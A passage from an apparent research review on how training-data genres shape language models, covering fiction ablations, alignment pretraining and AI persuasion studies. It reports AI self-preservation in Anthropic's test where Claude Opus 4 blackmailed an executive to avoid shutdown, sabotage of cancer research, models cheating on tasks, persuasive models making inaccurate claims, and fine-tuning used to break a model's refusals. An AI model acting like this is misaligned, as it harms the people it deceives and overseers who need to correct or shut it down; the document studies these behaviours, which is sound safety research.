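| Summarisation | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 52.9 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 |

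The results behind the overall score are mixed. Fiction improved four of the nine skills and produced the most varied text of any subset. Two skills account for the whole gap between fiction and non-fiction: fairness and truthfulness, and Norwegian language, which covers comma placement, grammar correction and idioms.

Novels and newspapers lowered the truthfulness score by almost exactly the same amount, so the low score is not a sign that novels teach models to lie. The truthfulness questions also test whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so a low score reflects mistakes rather than an attempt to mislead. The same score includes a test of social bias.

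Several features of the design make the overall fall hard to interpret:

- The starting model had no additional training, so the models being compared differ in total training as well as in genre. The comparison between fiction and non-fiction is fairer.
- Every copy trained for the same number of steps, but the fiction collection was smaller. The model therefore repeated each novel about 2.3 times as often as another copy repeated each non-fiction book.
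- The novels came at the end of training, when text about literature contributes relatively little by the estimate of Nishida and colleagues. Fiction might have helped more at the beginning.
- The fall averages only about 0.6 points per skill, and the project trained one model per subset, so chance could explain it.

The starting corpus also contained out-of-copyright books and a great deal of web text, which included some fiction. Mímir measured the effect of adding more fiction rather than of training without any.

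None of the 28 tasks could have detected a change in persuasion or deceptive role-play. They compare a model's answers with reference answers, as in translation and comma placement, or measure properties of its text such as repetition and sentence length. None recorded readers' opinions or gave the model a fact to conceal. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests suited to fiction, and suggest creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language.

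In the same project, another model trained from scratch on a larger corpus, with all the publishers' material and more web text, beat the starting model by 28 points on the sum of nine skill scores. The gap fell to 13 points after both models had trained on nearly 5,000 examples of instructions and responses. It was less than 3 points when the researchers instead started with copies of Mistral 7B, which had already trained mostly on English, and trained one copy on each corpus. Later training, or a large amount of earlier training on other text, may therefore shrink the differences that a particular source makes. But these comparisons mix books with newspapers and web pages, so they can't show that this would happen with fiction.

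### Removing one genre at a time

Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) controlled the amount of text more carefully in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, a study of Québec French. They further trained CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.35 billion parameters, on 30 million tokens. They then repeated the training, each time replacing one genre with more text from the others, and averaged the results over three seeds. In the main test, the model chose the meaning of a regional expression from ten options. It scored 27.5 before the additional training.

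| Genre removed | Share of corpus | Score on regional expressions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.7 | 15.9 |
| Literature | 18% | 28.3 | 10.5 |
| Encyclopaedia | 36% | 33.8 | 16.3 |
| News | 7% | 34.8 | 15.9 |
| Forums and social media | 36% | 34.9 | 15.7 |
| Speech and video comments | 3% | 33.7 | 15.9 |

The additional training raised the score by 6.2 points, and removing literature eliminated 5.4 of them, or 87%. Literature made up 18% of the corpus, so its share of the gain was about five times its share of the text. This ratio is a version of D calculated from an ablation instead of influence scores. Removing the encyclopaedia, which was twice as large as the literature, made no difference.

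A body of literature can have an effect out of proportion to its size, but the effect here was on vocabulary. Khan and colleagues suspect that the literary works, which are old enough to be out of copyright, contain more of the traditional expressions in the test. There is no reason to expect a similarly disproportionate effect on persuasion. The tests also covered only understanding, so it is unclear whether the model became better at writing like somebody from Québec.

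The benefit depended on how capable a model already was. Further training on a mixture of literature, encyclopaedia articles and news raised CroissantLLM's score by 8.2 points, but it lowered the scores of the two strongest of the nine models tested by 1.4 and 2.2 points. Khan and colleagues used a method that changes a model only slightly, so their results may understate what stronger models could gain.

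The perplexity scores in the table's last column affect how much weight to give Roland and So's results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The model trained without literature had by far the lowest perplexity but the worst score on regional expressions. Khan and colleagues explain that removing dense literary prose made the held-out text easier to predict. Roland and So avoided this problem by testing both models on the same text, but their main measure was still word prediction, which can improve without a matching gain in the model's abilities.

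Retraining a model without a source takes a lot of compute, so Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, tried to make a trained model forget the source instead. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to give text from the source a lower probability, and stopped when that text was as hard for the model to predict as a shuffled version of it. During this process, they also trained the model on other text to limit the side effects. Forgetting books made 16 capabilities decline by more than the average across all the datasets they tested, the broadest effect of any dataset.

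Zhao and colleagues did not separate fiction from non-fiction. Making a model forget a source also differs from never training it on that source. After the model forgot Wikipedia's mathematics articles, its perplexity on physics articles nearly doubled. A model made to forget novels might also lose some conversational skill it had learned from forums, which would make fiction look more necessary than it is.

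### Social reasoning and dialogue

Persuading or deceiving people takes some understanding of them, so the most relevant tests in the larger ablation studies are those of social reasoning. In the experiments by Myntti and colleagues, models trained on "narrative" or on opinion pieces did well on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. However, the "narrative" category consists of news and blogs, so this result doesn't support the fiction account. The differences were also tiny, and the largest improvement over the whole of training was about 3 percentage points. The only explicitly literary category was song lyrics and poems. The model trained on it had the lowest average score of all, though none of the benchmarks tested poetry.

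SocialIQA is also hard to use in small experiments. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether results from small models predict which of two corpora will work better for a billion-parameter model, and found SocialIQA hard to predict at every size. So if removing fiction from a very small model's training data didn't change its social reasoning, that would be weak evidence about a larger model.

Drama consists mostly of dialogue, so it would be useful to know what a model learns from dialogue alone. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a small model trained only on conversations between children and their caregivers, and concludes that this training was not enough to make the model communicative. If the same held for scripts, a model would need other text before it could use what it had learned from plays. But conversations with young children contain few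 of the schemes and hidden motives that make drama relevant here.

### The missing measurement

No known study has measured how removing fiction affects a model's ability to persuade readers, keep up a lie, imitate a particular person or pass for human. The same is true of other kinds of text. Myntti and colleagues trained a model only on what they call "informational persuasion", which covers advertisements and commercial sites, but they tested it on science questions, sentence completion and similar tasks, not on whether its writing persuades anybody.

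Researchers can't easily test the effect of fiction with existing models. BERT is unsuited to conversation, and the Mímir team does not plan to release the models it trained on publishers' books. Magnusson and colleagues are releasing all of their models, including some trained on the Dolma corpus without its Reddit threads. A researcher could use those to study the effect of forum discussion, at least on simple tests, but the collection includes no models trained on Dolma without its books.

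The experiment would take a lot of compute but is feasible. Training Mímir's starting model took about 50,000 GPU-hours. Training three such models with fiction and three without would take about 300,000, slightly more than the 270,000 that the whole project used. All six would need the same post-training, and researchers should test them before and after it, because post-training could hide or remove a difference between the models.

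Researchers would also need a third set of models, trained with fiction but without an equal amount of forum debate. If removing either kind of text weakened the models' persuasion by the same amount, fiction would have no special role in it.

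## Whether stories about AI make AI systems misbehave

Researchers have trained a language model on data with almost no text about AI, whether fiction or nonfiction, to find out whether AI systems misbehave because their training data describes AI systems misbehaving. Such descriptions appear in science fiction and in news reports, essays and scientific papers about the dangers of AI. An assistant's instructions usually say that it is an AI. If most of the AIs in the training data deceive people or resist being switched off, the model may predict that the assistant will do the same. This hypothesis is called *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what an AI's developers intend.

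*Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article on the news site Transformer, gives a harmless example of how text about AI could affect a model's behavior. Researchers fine-tuned a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. The model had combined two facts from its training data and acted on them, although neither was an instruction. The text doesn't have to be fiction, so a news report that chatbots lie could have the same effect as a novel about a lying robot.

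### Training on less text about AI, and on more

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The main difference between the four models was how much text about AI they trained on, and of what kind:

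- The *unfiltered* model trained on the ordinary corpus.
- The *filtered* model trained on a corpus with almost no text about AI. The researchers removed 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, and filled the gap by repeating some of what was left.
- A third model trained on the ordinary corpus plus *bad examples*, which are machine-written documents about AIs that misbehave. These made up about 1% of its data.
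- A fourth model trained on the ordinary corpus plus a similar amount of *good examples*, about AIs that behave well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, and the worse action would typically help an AI survive, gain power or keep its own goals. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model itself. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety.

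The good and bad examples came from 2,671 of these questions. For each one, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses the worse action, and about as many in which it chooses the better one. The documents mixed fiction, in the form of science fiction and film plots, with research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents and test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

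The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the worse action. The last two columns give results after post-training, with an instruction telling the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched questions | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
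| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Bad examples at the end only | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Good examples at the end only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Filtered, with good examples | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

Removing text about AI cut the base model's bad choices from 45% to 31% on the matched questions and from 40% to 22% on the unmatched ones. Adding bad examples throughout training raised bad choices from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and had no effect on the unmatched ones. Good examples cut bad choices to 9% on the matched questions and 6% on the unmatched ones.

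The unfiltered model chose the worse action 45% of the time, which is less alarming given that random guessing would produce 50%. This model also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position, which pulls its score towards 50% because the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. Part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models may reflect how well each handled the format, rather than how each predicts an AI will behave.

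Guessing can't explain the results for models that received their examples late. These models trained on an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half of which were either good or bad examples. With bad examples, the model chose the worse action 74% of the time on matched questions and 68% on unmatched ones. This is strong evidence that text about AI can change how a model behaves when told that it is an AI. It is less certain how much ordinary web text does this, especially since Tice and colleagues did only one training run for each condition.

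### A filter for a topic, not a genre

The filter removed nearly all discussion of AI in every genre, so the drop from 45% to 31% does not measure the effect of science fiction. It used a list of words to exclude any document that named a fictional villain such as HAL 9000 or Skynet, named an AI company, or contained a technical term such as "large language model". It also excluded documents that mentioned a robot or other intelligent entity along with a negative word such as "kills" or "dangerous".

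Tice and colleagues wanted the filter to catch all 230 documents about misaligned AI or hostile machines in a test sample, so they accepted many false alarms. For example, the filter removed a news article about the ethics of military AI, with a caption about a robot that looks for land mines, and a podcast transcript that included an advertisement for a networking course. Most of the keywords that triggered the filter most often were technical terms, such as "neural networks".

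A rough calculation also suggests that much of the removed text was not fiction. The pretraining corpus was DCLM, and in the comparison by Wettig and colleagues, creative writing made up 5.4% of a corpus filtered in a similar way. Even if the filter had removed every story and poem, these would make up less than 60% of the 9.3% it removed. The true share must be much lower, since most stories don't mention AI. The filter mostly kept novels about human liars and con artists.

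Researchers could separate the effects of genre and topic by training one model on data with only the fiction about AI removed and another on data with only an equal amount of nonfiction about AI removed. Each model in this experiment took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, at an estimated cost of $35,000, so a well-funded research group could afford this comparison. Training a model of this size without any fiction would cost about the same.

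### After post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The model with good examples still did best. On matched questions, it chose the worse action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The advantage of filtering shrank from 14 points to 6.

Most surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples throughout went from choosing the worse action 51% of the time to 21% after post-training, which left it better behaved than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early experience of bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which post-training can then suppress more easily. But a model trained on bad examples only at the end still chose the worse action 43% of the time after post-training, and the proposed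 explanation does not account for why timing should reverse the effect. The model trained on bad examples throughout had also improved sharply early in midtraining, while it was still training on them, and the researchers have no clear explanation for that either.

Their post-training was also a weak test of whether early effects last, because its safety examples mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, whereas the questions are about deception and power-seeking. An effect that survives this training might still disappear under training that targets those behaviors. The finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers created the post-training data that Tice and colleagues used, chose the worse action only 13% of the time without training on any of the good examples written to match the questions. Olmo 3 differs from Tice and colleagues' models in too many ways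 to identify the reason.

### Good behaviour in essays and in novels

Tice and colleagues also tried teaching good behaviour through stories alone. For one model, they used 881 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI. In one of these, Huckleberry Finn has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. For another model, they used 28,872 stories (346 million tokens) about a virtuous entity with an invented name, then told the model that it was this entity. They trained each model on its stories during midtraining, after pretraining it on filtered text.

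The stories worked much less well than the mixed documents. The model trained on the stories made bad choices less often than the unfiltered model, but it had also trained on filtered text, which could account for some of the improvement.

The researchers offer two explanations. The mixed documents described the same kinds of situation as the test questions, while the stories mostly did not. The documents were also denser, because nearly every sentence concerned what an AI did and why, whereas much of a story is about scenery, plot and other characters. The second explanation would count against a high value of D for fiction, at least for this behaviour, since it implies that models learn less per token from stories. But the comparison changed genre and subject together, so it can't show which mattered. A fair test would present the same situations both as stories and as essays.

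### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic has made the best-known claim that science fiction influences AI behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the test in question. An AI with access to a company's email finds out that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In 96% of runs, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he left it running. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79% of runs. The scenario was invented, and Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in real use.

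Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded it.
2. Other parts of post-training, such as training for particular skills, had generalised badly.
3. Safety training had not covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, while the blackmail test gave the model control of tools such as email. When the researchers ran a smaller version of their post-training on a smaller model, its misbehaviour declined slightly and then levelled off. If post-training had been teaching the model to blackmail people, its misbehaviour should have increased.

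Kutasov and colleagues found more evidence in a related test, in which the AI could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged the research less often when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, chosen at random. They infer that a different name detaches the model from the character shaped by safety training, and that the model then continues the prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story, predicting how an AI in such a story would behave.

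The researchers also tried to change those expectations. They gave a base model Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave, and had it write stories about superintelligent AIs that live by these principles. The stories were clearly fictional and not specifically about blackmail. A base model trained on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary conversations misbehaved significantly less often than one trained only on the conversations.

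Larger datasets had larger effects. With a mixture of documents about the constitution and a large number of positive stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues supplemented such documents with about 12,000 stories, many of them simply about an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly, and misbehaviour fell by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. This is better evidence for an effect of fiction than the drop to 19%, which followed training on stories and other genres together. But the stories also added 30 million tokens about well-behaved AI, and the researchers do not report a comparison with the same amount of nonfiction.

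### From "most likely" to "traced"

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. In an announcement on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil", a category that also includes essays and safety research. The Next Web reported that the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) more carefully presented the explanation as Anthropic's view. Futurism's *Blame Game* accused the company of blaming humanity for its model's behaviour.

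Kutasov and colleagues inferred the role of science fiction from the name change and from the success of the positive stories. They did not remove science fiction from a model's training data, or use influence functions or any other attribution method to trace the behaviour to particular texts.

The name change is good evidence that Claude's safety training was partly tied to the name Claude, but it reveals little about what the model falls back on under another name. That could be science fiction, essays about dangerous AI, or crime stories about people. In the blackmail scenario, somebody who is about to lose everything knows a powerful man's secret, which is a common plot in thrillers about humans. If the model was imitating a human blackmailer, removing stories about AI would have little effect.

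The success of positive stories is even weaker evidence that bad stories cause misbehavior, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. In the clearest example, Tice and colleagues trained a model on data filtered to remove almost all text about AI, good or bad, and it chose the worse action 31% of the time. Adding good examples cut this to 4%. The good examples can't have worked mainly by counteracting bad stories, because the filter had removed nearly all of those.

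Anthropic's own experiments also show that the success of a remedy does not reveal the cause of the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. These conversations are not stories, and the AI in them is not in danger. Training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests had, at best, cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to about 3%, and 3 million tokens of the advice conversations reduced it about as much. It does not follow that Claude resorted to blackmail because it had given too little advice.

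The science fiction explanation is still plausible. Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to estimate which training texts most affected a model's answers. A scene with HAL ranked first for an answer in which an AI refused to be shut down, though the texts they found for two other answers were mostly essays. But the most specific known case of a model copying a misbehaving AI involves research transcripts. The news outlet Transformer reports that during Claude 4's training, the model sometimes adopted the character of a deceptive AI from an Anthropic experiment. Anthropic thought this was probably because the model had trained on published transcripts of the experiment.

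Two inexpensive tests would help answer this question. Researchers could give a base model the blackmail scenario with a human employee in place of the AI, and check whether the employee resorts to blackmail as often. They could also use influence functions to estimate which training documents make the model favor the blackmail message over one in which the AI accepts its replacement, and see whether stories about AI contribute more than stories about people or essays about AI.

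### A partial replication at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is the closest thing so far to a replication of the work by Tice and colleagues. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, after its standard pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good examples, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same amount of bad examples. A third copy skipped this step. They then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks. They left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect of the documents.

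On the original two-choice questions, the copy with good examples did best and the copy with bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, though, and all three copies behaved much better overall.

On other tests, the differences mostly disappeared. The researchers ran seven evaluations of the models' answers in chat, including one that used real ChatGPT conversations likely to elicit deception. On five, the copies with good and bad examples did about equally well. The copy with good examples did better on the blackmail test, while the copy with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models had to act on their own, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores were not significantly different.

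The copy with bad examples did at least as well as the copy without any on every chat test, including the one for blackmail. This result fits the hypothesis least well, because if models simply imitate the AIs described in their training data, the copy with bad examples should have done worse. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made AI misbehaviour a more prominent subject to the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. Further reinforcement learning also affected most of the chat scores more than the documents did.

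This doesn't refute Anthropic's findings. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's principles and the reasons for them, many of which discussed Claude by name, and found that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. But their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers, so theirs might have reinforced what the documents taught. OpenAI also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few, or that documents may work better earlier in training. Together, the results suggest that the effect of such text depends heavily on what it contains and on the training that follows, so a result from two-choice questions is a poor guide to how an assistant will act.

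### The case that stories matter little

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems turn against their makers. Critics argued that such scenarios could cause the behavior they describe. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which mainly argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from a film. It even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which is rare among fictional robots.

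The group also discusses a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats to get high scores on its tasks, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first version cheated more. But every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour, rather than just the format of its answers, greatly reduced the cheating. AI Futures Project expects post-training to become even more important as developers devote more of their computing to it.

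This argument is strong for ordinary conversations, but the blackmail test seems to contradict it. Claude Opus 4 belongs to the same family of well-behaved assistants that the group cites, and it still chose blackmail in almost every run. Kutasov and colleagues explain that post-training dominates in the situations it covers, and what a model learned in pretraining takes over elsewhere. On this view, stories about AI matter most in unusual, high-stakes situations, which developers find hardest to anticipate.

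Another objection is that a capable AI system could find reasons to resist being switched off without having read stories about it. A science fiction writer who commented on the article in Transformer argued that fictional AIs resist because an AI with almost any goal has a good reason to do so. The experiment by Tice and colleagues can't test this, because its models had 6.9 billion parameters and chose between two written answers, which doesn't require planning. An experiment with a much more capable model trained on filtered text could. If that model resisted shutdown as often as one trained on unfiltered text, imitation of fictional AIs would be an unlikely reason.

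Other sceptics doubt the reports of misbehaviour. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that such reports reveal more about people than about language models. Her example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of how GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. Gefter considers this account wildly misleading and cites the transcripts of the experiment. Her criticism is a reminder that a report of scheming can itself be a story, but it does not apply well to the comparisons above, in which researchers varied a model's training text or the name of the AI and measured the difference.

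Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who studies the hypothesis, told Transformer that it is still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. O'Brien, who worked on the study with Tice, considers the effect real but is unsure whether it is among the most important risks, or whether it becomes stronger or weaker in larger models.

### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

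Developers can remove text about misbehaving AI from the training data or add text about well-behaved AI. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding text worked far better. Good examples alone cut the base model's bad choices on matched questions by 36 percentage points, while filtering alone cut them by 14. For models trained on good examples, filtering lowered the rate of bad choices after post-training only from 9% to 7%. O'Brien says this is why the researchers did not make filtering a main recommendation.

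The comparison favours good examples somewhat, because language models wrote them to fit the test, while the filter was a crude list of words. The unmatched questions only partly correct for this, since Claude wrote them in the same way and on similar subjects. But there is also good reason to expect good examples to work better, because many of them describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so a model trained on them learns about both the temptation and the better response. The filtered model learned about neither, and on a personality test it gave more manipulative and callous answers than the unfiltered model. The researchers suspect that it was answering almost at random because it barely knew what an AI system was.

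Adding good examples also lowered the models' average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. The examples didn't protect against later training on bad data. As in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on narrowly harmful advice made all of the models behave maliciously in general, including the one trained on good examples.

In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) accepts Anthropic's explanation. He compares the current situation to raising a child on nothing but frightening stories and would like to see better ones. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* warns that a more capable model might recognise that its makers had invented thousands of documents about kind AIs, conclude that they had tried to deceive it, and take on the role of a child who rebels against lying parents.

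A reply to the post points out that there is no experimental evidence for this outcome. It also cites research in which telling models that a document came from an unreliable source made little difference to what they learned from it. Developers could avoid the deception by telling the model that they invented the stories and why. Unlike a fake news report, an openly fictional story can show a model how to behave without presenting invented events as real.

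## Whether persuasion is learned from drama or from argument and later training

In the largest experiments so far on political persuasion by AI, language models changed people's opinions most when researchers told them to use plenty of facts and evidence. Novels and plays contain few facts about taxation or housing policy, so this suggests that models don't learn to persuade mainly from drama. But a model also has to choose the right fact for the person it is talking to, and it could have learned to do that from fiction.

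### What made models persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant had a written conversation about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which had instructions to persuade the participant of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

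The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points. They were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The table shows how much each change added to the effect and how it altered the percentage of the models' factual claims that were accurate.

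| Change | Added effect on opinion (points) | Change in accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining compute, same post-training | 1.8 | Increase |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (open models) | 0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
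| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | −10 to −16 in the two most persuasive models |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | Not given |

The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is the best evidence that later training matters. The researchers believe that the two differ only in their post-training, and the gap is larger than the 3.2 points they predict from multiplying a leading model's compute by a hundred. However, OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so the comparison can't show whether post-training taught the model new skills or brought out old ones.

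The experiment with a second model is more informative about this. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Because the selection process did not alter the small model, it could already write the more persuasive replies but did not reliably produce them, as one would expect if later training mostly elicits skills from pretraining.

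Pretraining also matters. The researchers gave a range of open models the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations, and each tenfold increase in pretraining compute still added 1.8 points. The gain may have come from more factual knowledge, better reasoning or a better understanding of people. Since all the models were trained on broad mixtures of text, the result does not show which genre was responsible.

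### The role of factual claims

In each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight prompts. One told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and others described a technique, such as storytelling, appealing to the participant's moral values or providing information. The model moved opinion by 10.6 points with the information prompt and 8.3 points with the basic one. No other prompt, including storytelling, beat the basic one by more than 1.4 points, and appealing to moral values did worse than the basic prompt.

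The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in about 91,000 conversations, and checked a sample of its counts against those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, with each extra claim corresponding to a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among models that companies had post-trained themselves.

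Models were often less accurate when they were more persuasive. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, models moved opinion by 15.9 points and made about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. On average, models made about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

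These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn persuasion mainly from drama. A model arguing for a higher minimum wage needs figures on prices and employment, which it can learn from news reports and economic research but rarely from a play. Even when the model invents the figures, presenting them as evidence is more common in reports, debates and advertisements than in dialogue between characters.

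But the experiments varied the models' prompts and later training, not the genres in their pretraining data. Whatever the prompt, the model had to follow what the participant believed, notice objections and answer them politely. If it had learned these skills from novels, it would have used them in all eight conditions, so comparing the conditions would not reveal the novels' effect. The storytelling result is also weak evidence about fiction. It shows that telling stories is not the best tactic in a short political conversation, but a model could still learn from stories how people change their minds and use that knowledge to choose which facts to present.

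### Newer models and real petitions

The link between facts and persuasion is less general than it first appeared. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same kind of information prompt to seven models, most of them newer, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Overall, the information prompt was no more effective than a plain instruction to persuade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people who took its side by 17 percentage points with the plain prompt and 20 with the information prompt. For GPT-5, the increase fell from 20 points with the plain prompt to 11 with the information prompt.

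Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Using sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people's opinions shifted. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and challenging the user's position had a negative one. Reverse causation may partly explain these correlations, since a model is more likely to suggest an action to someone who is already being persuaded.

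Storytelling was not among the ten strategies. A language model compiled the list by looking for differences between more and less persuasive groups of conversations, so it could have missed a technique that all the models used equally.

Facts also seem to matter less for getting people to act than for changing their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and pig welfare. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The information prompt was among the best of the eight prompts for changing attitudes, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Across the prompts, the effects on attitudes and signing were not significantly correlated.

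These results weaken the fact-based argument against drama, but they give drama little support either. Helping people plan when and how they would sign was the most effective single technique for getting signatures, adding 21.2 points. Leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6. An emotional approach, with vivid images and appeals to empathy, was less effective than either. The researchers took all of these techniques from work in psychology and politics and described them in the prompts, so the models did not need to have learned them from fiction. The differences between techniques were also small, and a prompt that let the model combine them did best, at 23.7 points.

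### Training a model on written arguments

If a model can become more persuasive by training on arguments alone, it may not need drama to learn this skill. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already altered to refuse fewer requests. The model still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which overcame the refusals. They then trained it on pairs of claims and arguments, and finally on comparisons between stronger and weaker arguments for the same claim.

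The 835 participants, all in the United States, were divided into five groups. Each person read texts on ten issues, such as whether to abolish the penny and whether Washington, DC should become a state, and rated their agreement before and after each text. The models tailored their texts to the reader's age, politics and values.

| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
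| Model trained on conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| The same model, then trained on arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, then trained on comparisons | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on arguments increased the average change from 0.103 to 0.178, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Training on comparisons added almost nothing. The baseline for the main result was a model trained on conspiracy pages, not the original Llama or a model trained on neutral text. Conspiracy training may have made the model worse at writing arguments, in which case some of the gain would be recovery of that lost ability.

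There are other reasons for caution. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study, and GPT-4 did no better than neutral text in it, whereas figures from Hackenburg and colleagues imply that a single GPT-4o message moved opinion by about 7 points out of 100. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant gain from fine-tuning on more than 9,000 successful conversations, perhaps because their models could already hold a conversation and had not first gone through conspiracy training.

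The experiment shows that a modest amount of non-narrative text can improve a model's persuasiveness, at least from that starting point. It does not show that the model learned to persuade from those arguments alone, because it had already completed pretraining, which probably included some fiction. The new examples may have taught it only to write one-sided texts in the format of the test. Another language model had also written some of the arguments, because Anthropic had collected them to compare its models with human writers.

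### More attempts to persuade

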